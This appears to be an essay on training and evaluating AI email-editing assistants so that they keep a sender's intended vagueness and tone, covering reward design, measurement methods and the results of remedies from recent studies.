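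On a scale from −3 to 3, the system cut the estimated gap from 0.43 to 0.21 for translated messages and from 1.01 to 0.12 for pairs of people with different ideas of politeness. But Fu and colleagues estimated these gaps with the same kind of statistical model that had chosen the devices, and no recipient rated the results. One rewrite had an estimated gap of only 0.01 even though it ended in a meaningless "for you", and another had a gap of 0.03 even though it dropped the writer's apology for a late reply.

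Fu and colleagues deliberately chose a quality they could mostly separate from a message's content. A hint is harder to separate, because changing "look again at" to "postpone" alters both the tone and what the supplier has put in writing.

### Messages with a private note

A developer could start by defining the target behaviour: unless the sender asks for something else, an edit should let the recipient infer what they could before, and shouldn't commit the sender to anything new. If a misreading could seriously hurt the recipient, the assistant should raise that with the sender.

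The next step would be to collect messages, each with a private note that the sender wrote before any editing. The note would record what the recipient should conclude, what the sender wants to keep out of writing, how the two people know each other, and what would happen if the recipient misunderstood. *Understanding and Supporting Formal Email Exchange by Answering AI-Generated Questions* (2025) describes an assistant that already collects some of this information through multiple-choice questions and a box for the relationship. Since the people Yao and colleagues observed often couldn't describe the tone they wanted, the form for the note should also let senders choose between finished sentences.

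Writers would then produce two versions of each message that differ only in explicitness. Here is a guarded version of the supplier's message:

> We may need to look again at the timing of phase two, and I'd welcome your thoughts.

And here is a plain one:

> We will need to delay phase two, and I'd welcome your thoughts on a new date.

Both versions are friendly, grammatical and about the same length. If the plain versions were usually shorter or colder, the model might learn to respond to length or warmth instead. The same two versions can then appear with different notes that change which one is better.

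| Supplier's private note | What the training should reward |
|---|---|
| "The subcontractor may still catch up. I don't want to announce a delay yet." | Keeping the guarded version |
| "My director is discussing dates with the client and asked me not to." | Keeping the guarded version |
| "We'll be three weeks late and the client needs to plan for it." | Choosing the plain version |
| "We'll be late. The client is about to pay for a crew and can't get the money back." | Recommending the plain version to the supplier |

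*Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* introduced a dataset in which a stated context reverses the preferred answer. If the examples favour the hedged and direct versions equally often, a model that keeps every hedge will be right only half the time.

In use, the assistant often won't have the note. Suppose 70% of suppliers who paste in the bare sentence want the guarded version. A model that always keeps it will be wrong 30% of the time, and more examples of the same kind won't help. If the penalty is 1 for a wrong edit and 0.1 for a question, keeping the wording has an average penalty of 0.3, so asking is better, assuming the answer settles the matter. If 95% want the guarded version, the average penalty for keeping it falls to 0.05 and the question isn't worth asking. The training should therefore include some examples without a note, and reward asking a question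 or offering both versions when the stakes justify it.

### Borrowing from newer training methods

*Teaching LLMs Human-Like Editing of Inappropriate Argumentation via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a model to suggest separate edits, as a human editor would. Part of the reward is the share of edits that pass checks for fluency, consistency and similarity to the original. The rest is a score for how appropriate the whole text is after the passing edits are applied. Separate edits would let the supplier accept a comma and reject the deletion of "may". To train a model to handle deliberate vagueness, the developer would have to replace the appropriateness score with one for preserving the intended readings.

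Other researchers have trained models to use hedges more precisely. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) builds examples in which each range of confidence has its own wording, such as "impossible" for anything below 10%. In one stage of *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026), a model rewrites sentences to convey a specified level of confidence, using hedges from a list. These methods show that developers can train how a model hedges, but they match the hedges to the model's own confidence. The first supplier is certain that phase two will be late and writes "may" for another reason, so training that matched hedges to confidence would treat that "may" as a mistake.

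Some training discourages hedges. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), a method for training models to write image captions, allows roughly one hedge for every 90 words and multiplies the reward by about 0.905 for each extra one. That is sensible for captions, where a hedge such as "possibly a dog" has no diplomatic purpose. Under the same rule, the supplier's 17-word message would be penalised from its first hedge, so "may" alone would reduce its reward by almost a tenth.

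### Measuring certainty and tone

To find out whether training has worked, a developer has to measure what an edit changed. Belem and colleagues define the change in certainty as

> δ = c(rewrite) − c(original)

where c runs from 0 to 1. Their distortion rate is the share of rewrites for which δ isn't zero. Since nobody can observe c directly, their model judge, GPT-5.4 mini, compared each pair of texts on a five-point scale. It judged every pair twice, with the order reversed. If the two judgements pointed the same way but differed in strength, the researchers used the weaker one, and if they pointed in opposite directions, the pair counted as a tie.

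To validate the judge, 129 people rated 240 pairs. They agreed with one another only slightly, with a Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.25, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The judge's ratings correlated with the group's average at 0.47, compared with 0.34 for a typical individual's. The judge is therefore a better guide to the group's view than one person, but still only a moderate one. The validation covered single sentences about science, so anyone using the judge on emails would need to validate it again.

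Chen and Chen, whose work on tone found that heavy polishing hides hostility, measure how much of a signal survives:

> retention = correlation(readings of polished texts, original ratings) / correlation(readings of originals, original ratings)

Here the readings come from the model trained on people's ratings. For toxicity after polishing by Llama 3.1 8B, the two correlations were 0.345 and 0.830, so the first was 42% of the second.

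Chen and Chen then retrained the reader on polished texts to see whether it could adapt. Its correlation rose from 0.345 to 0.533, recovering 39% of the drop from 0.830. They call the recoverable part a shift and the rest a collapse. A client who knows that the supplier's assistant adds "Thanks so much!" to everything can learn to ignore the phrase. But if the assistant makes annoyed and cheerful messages almost the same, experience won't help the client tell them apart.

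Retention depends only on the order in which texts rank, so it would be 100% even if an assistant made every message equally blunter. Chen and Chen therefore also plot how far polishing moves the readings at each level of the scale. This shift matters for the supplier, whose client sees one message and has no others to rank it against. All of their readers were models, so their results don't show what human recipients would recover.

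### Ten readers of the phase-two message

Neither measure records what readers think a message implies. Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, get closer with a measure called DELTA, which they designed for laws and policies. Raters decide whether a text permits a specific case and whether it prohibits it. Each rater's two answers combine into a score of 0, ½ or 1, and someone who answers no to both questions gets ½. If x̄ is the average score, the disagreement over that case is

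> d = 4x̄(1 − x̄)

and a text's DELTA score is the average of d over all the cases.

To adapt this measure to the supplier's message, an evaluator could ask ten readers whether it is safe to book a crew for the original date. If five say yes and five say no, d = 4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 1. If nine say no and one says yes, d = 0.36. If none of the ten can tell, d is also 1, but splitting the formula shows that the uncertainty is within each reader rather than between readers.

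Dong and colleagues compared the scores of simulated raters with those of real people on 20 university speech policies, and found a correlation of 0.48. Asking a model directly how ambiguous a policy was worked much less well. When the researchers designed a set of policies to expose this weakness, the direct ratings ranked them in nearly the reverse order. An evaluator should therefore ask a model what readers would conclude from an email, rather than whether the email is still ambiguous. The scores also depend on the choice of cases and raters, so they can't serve as an absolute standard.

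The same researchers tested whether ambiguous proposals attract wider support, as Eisenberg's idea of unified diversity might suggest. They found no stable sign of this in four online public consultations. The result is a reason not to reward ambiguity for its own sake, but it doesn't refute the case for constructive ambiguity in diplomacy, because participants voted on statements and didn't have to sign an agreement.

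A developer can also ask readers for their interpretation and compare the results before and after an edit. Suppose ten clients read the supplier's original message and ten similar clients read a rewrite. These numbers are invented:

| What the reader thinks the supplier means | Original | Rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Phase two will be late | 5 | 9 |
| The date is in doubt and they want to discuss it | 3 | 1 |
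| This is a routine check and nothing is wrong | 2 | 0 |

Entropy measures how widely the readings are spread:

> H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the share of readers with each interpretation. The original has an entropy of 0.500 + 0.521 + 0.464 ≈ 1.49 bits, and the rewrite has 0.137 + 0.332 ≈ 0.47 bits. Readers of the rewrite agree much more about what it means.

Sharma and Bhatt (2026), in *Clear Messages, Ambiguous Audiences*, use a simpler measure, the share of people who choose the most common interpretation. In this example it rises from 50% to 90%. Across 5,000 social media posts by American politicians, they found average agreement above 99%, but the disagreement was concentrated in particular places. For example, people could usually identify the purpose of a post about constituency matters but were less sure whom it addressed. An evaluator who asks readers only whether an email is polite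 could similarly find near-perfect agreement and miss their disagreement about the date.

Equal entropy wouldn't prove that the readings had stayed the same. A different rewrite might lead two readers to expect a delay, three to think the date is in doubt, and five to see a routine check. The entropy would still be 1.49 bits because the groups are the same sizes, but half of the readers would miss the hint instead of a fifth.

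Total variation distance detects this change. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between the shares:

> TV = ½ Σ |p_after − p_before|

For the rewrite in the table, TV = ½(0.4 + 0.2 + 0.2) = 0.4, so at least four in ten readers would have to change their interpretation to turn one pattern into the other. For the rewrite with equal entropy, TV is 0.3. Chance is a serious problem with so few readers. If the true shares were 50%, 30% and 20%, two groups of ten reading the *same* message would differ by about 0.24 on average. With 100 readers in each group, they would differ by about 0.08.

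A large distance also isn't always bad, so the developer still needs the private note. Suppose one reader in ten thinks the original admits a delay, and seven in ten think the rewrite does. The first supplier wants the client to realise that the date may not hold, without admitting a delay. A simple reward would subtract the share of readers who see an admission from the share who draw the intended conclusion. The original scores 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 and the rewrite scores 1.0 − 0.7 = 0.3. For a supplier who was just in a hurry and doesn't mind admitting the delay, the reward would be only the share who draw the intended conclusion, so the rewrite would score higher, at 1.0 against 0.8.

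### How well remedies have worked

Several teams have tried to make assistants distort writers' meaning less, though none tested deliberately vague emails. The table gives results for adding instructions to the prompt, and for having the system write several drafts and pick the one it predicts will distort the writer's stance least.

| Remedy | What the researchers measured | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|
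| Instructions to preserve meaning and certainty, and add nothing unsupported | Science paraphrases with changed certainty (Belem and colleagues) | 50.6% | 40.1% |
| The same instructions | News rewrites with changed certainty (Belem and colleagues) | 64.3% | 41.9% |
| Instruction to preserve tone | Politeness signal kept by Llama 3.1 8B (Chen and Chen) | 67% | 74% |
| Instruction to preserve stance | How much more extreme the writer seemed, in points out of 100 (Röttger and colleagues) | 7.4 | 6.2 (not significant) |
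| Picking the least distorting draft | The same | 7.4 | 3.4 |

Belem and colleagues added their instructions one at a time. Telling models to preserve the meaning and not to invent anything made them raise and lower certainty less often, but they still raised it more often than they lowered it. Only adding the instruction about certainty made the two roughly equal, and even then about 40% of the rewrites changed how certain the claim sounded. A supplier who types "keep my level of certainty" can therefore expect less bias towards raising it, but the model will still often change it.

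The instruction to preserve tone worked best with Qwen3 14B, which then changed only 2% of the words and kept almost all of every signal. Llama 3.1 8B still changed 37%. Across all their tests, Chen and Chen found that each additional 10% of words changed came with a loss of 9.7 points of the toxicity signal and 7.8 points of politeness. Asking for lighter edits is therefore one of the better remedies, and it needs no new training. But these figures are averages over many messages, and a light edit can still change what a particular message means, as when deleting "may" changes only 6% of the supplier's sentence but removes the hedge.

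Warning the writer did less. In another experiment, Röttger and colleagues showed some writers a pop-up about how AI tends to distort opinions. It had no reliable effect on how often they edited the AI text (about 23% of the time without a warning) or how often they preferred it. Highlighting changes may help people who are already checking for them. *TreeWriter* (2026), a study of a tool for writing long documents, reports that highlights helped users compare versions, but many still accepted suggestions without examining them closely. A note about a specific phrase, such as "I changed 'look again at' to 'postpone', which mentions a delay", might do better than a general warning, but these studies didn't test one.

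Picking from several drafts was the most effective remedy in the table, cutting the distortion of stance by 54.6%. It was also the closest to the training proposed here, because Röttger and colleagues trained the selection models on readers' judgements. But writers preferred the AI text to their own in 48.8% of cases, down from 58.9%. The selected drafts also made writers seem less clear and confident than the usual AI drafts did, and writers like to seem clear and confident. A company that chose between assistants by asking users which they preferred might reject the more faithful one.

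A less obvious drawback of clarifying questions is that they may make people check answers less carefully. In *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), 180 people made everyday decisions, such as choosing a flat, with an assistant that either answered at once or asked two questions first. Some answers broke a requirement the person had been given. People who were asked questions felt better understood, but they spent an average of 55 seconds reviewing the answer, compared with 81 seconds for the others. They accepted 52% of the faulty answers unchanged, while the others accepted 39%. They also accepted more of the correct answers, so the questions seem to have made them less critical in general.

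Among those who had answered questions, acceptance was higher when the fault concerned a topic the assistant had asked about (60%) than when it didn't (43%). A supplier who has just told an assistant not to mention the delay may therefore be especially likely to miss the word "postpone" in the draft. The experiment didn't involve messages, and a supplier might read an email to an important client more carefully than a participant reads about an imaginary flat. Still, an assistant that asks questions at the start should also check the draft with the supplier at the end. It could show the sentence about timing again, next to the original, and ask whether the sentence still commits the supplier to no more than they intended.

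The assistant could skip some of these questions if it remembered the user's earlier answers. Many participants in Yao and colleagues' study wanted to reuse changes that had worked. If a supplier has restored "may" three times, that is better evidence of what they want than a guess about suppliers in general, at least in messages to the same client.

### Judges that share the writer's taste

Training on this scale would need far more comparisons than people could make, so model judges would make most of them. A judge that favours the same style as the assistant may fail to penalise the assistant's habits, or even reward them. Fein and colleagues found that reward models' scores correlate with how typical a text is of a particular language model's writing. The average correlation was about 0.1, but it reached 0.2 to 0.4 in either direction for individual models. These larger correlations would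 account for 4% to 16% of the variation in how the reward models ranked texts.

If the assistant and its judge both favour warm, formal emails, the judge will score a warmer version of the client's curt "Noted" as an improvement. If the developer uses the same judge for both training and testing, the scores will rise as the assistant erases more signs of annoyance. A stronger judge may not solve the problem, because the stronger judges in the workplace email game seemed to prefer more tactful emails, and a preference for tact could lead a judge to favour removing a deliberate snub.

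Researchers have taken some precautions. Belem and colleagues used a GPT model to judge other GPT models, so they checked that an older, unrelated classifier ranked the GPT models in the same order. One of the models Chen and Chen used as readers also polished texts, so their main results for that reader use texts polished by a different model. A developer could go further by training with one family of judges and testing with another, although models from different companies may have learned similar preferences from similar data.

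Human recipients are the best protection. A developer could keep a few hundred messages with private notes out of training and have people read the messages in the role of the client, the manager or the colleague. Paying the readers would cost little compared with training a model. It may be harder to find senders who will share a real message and explain what they were trying not to say.
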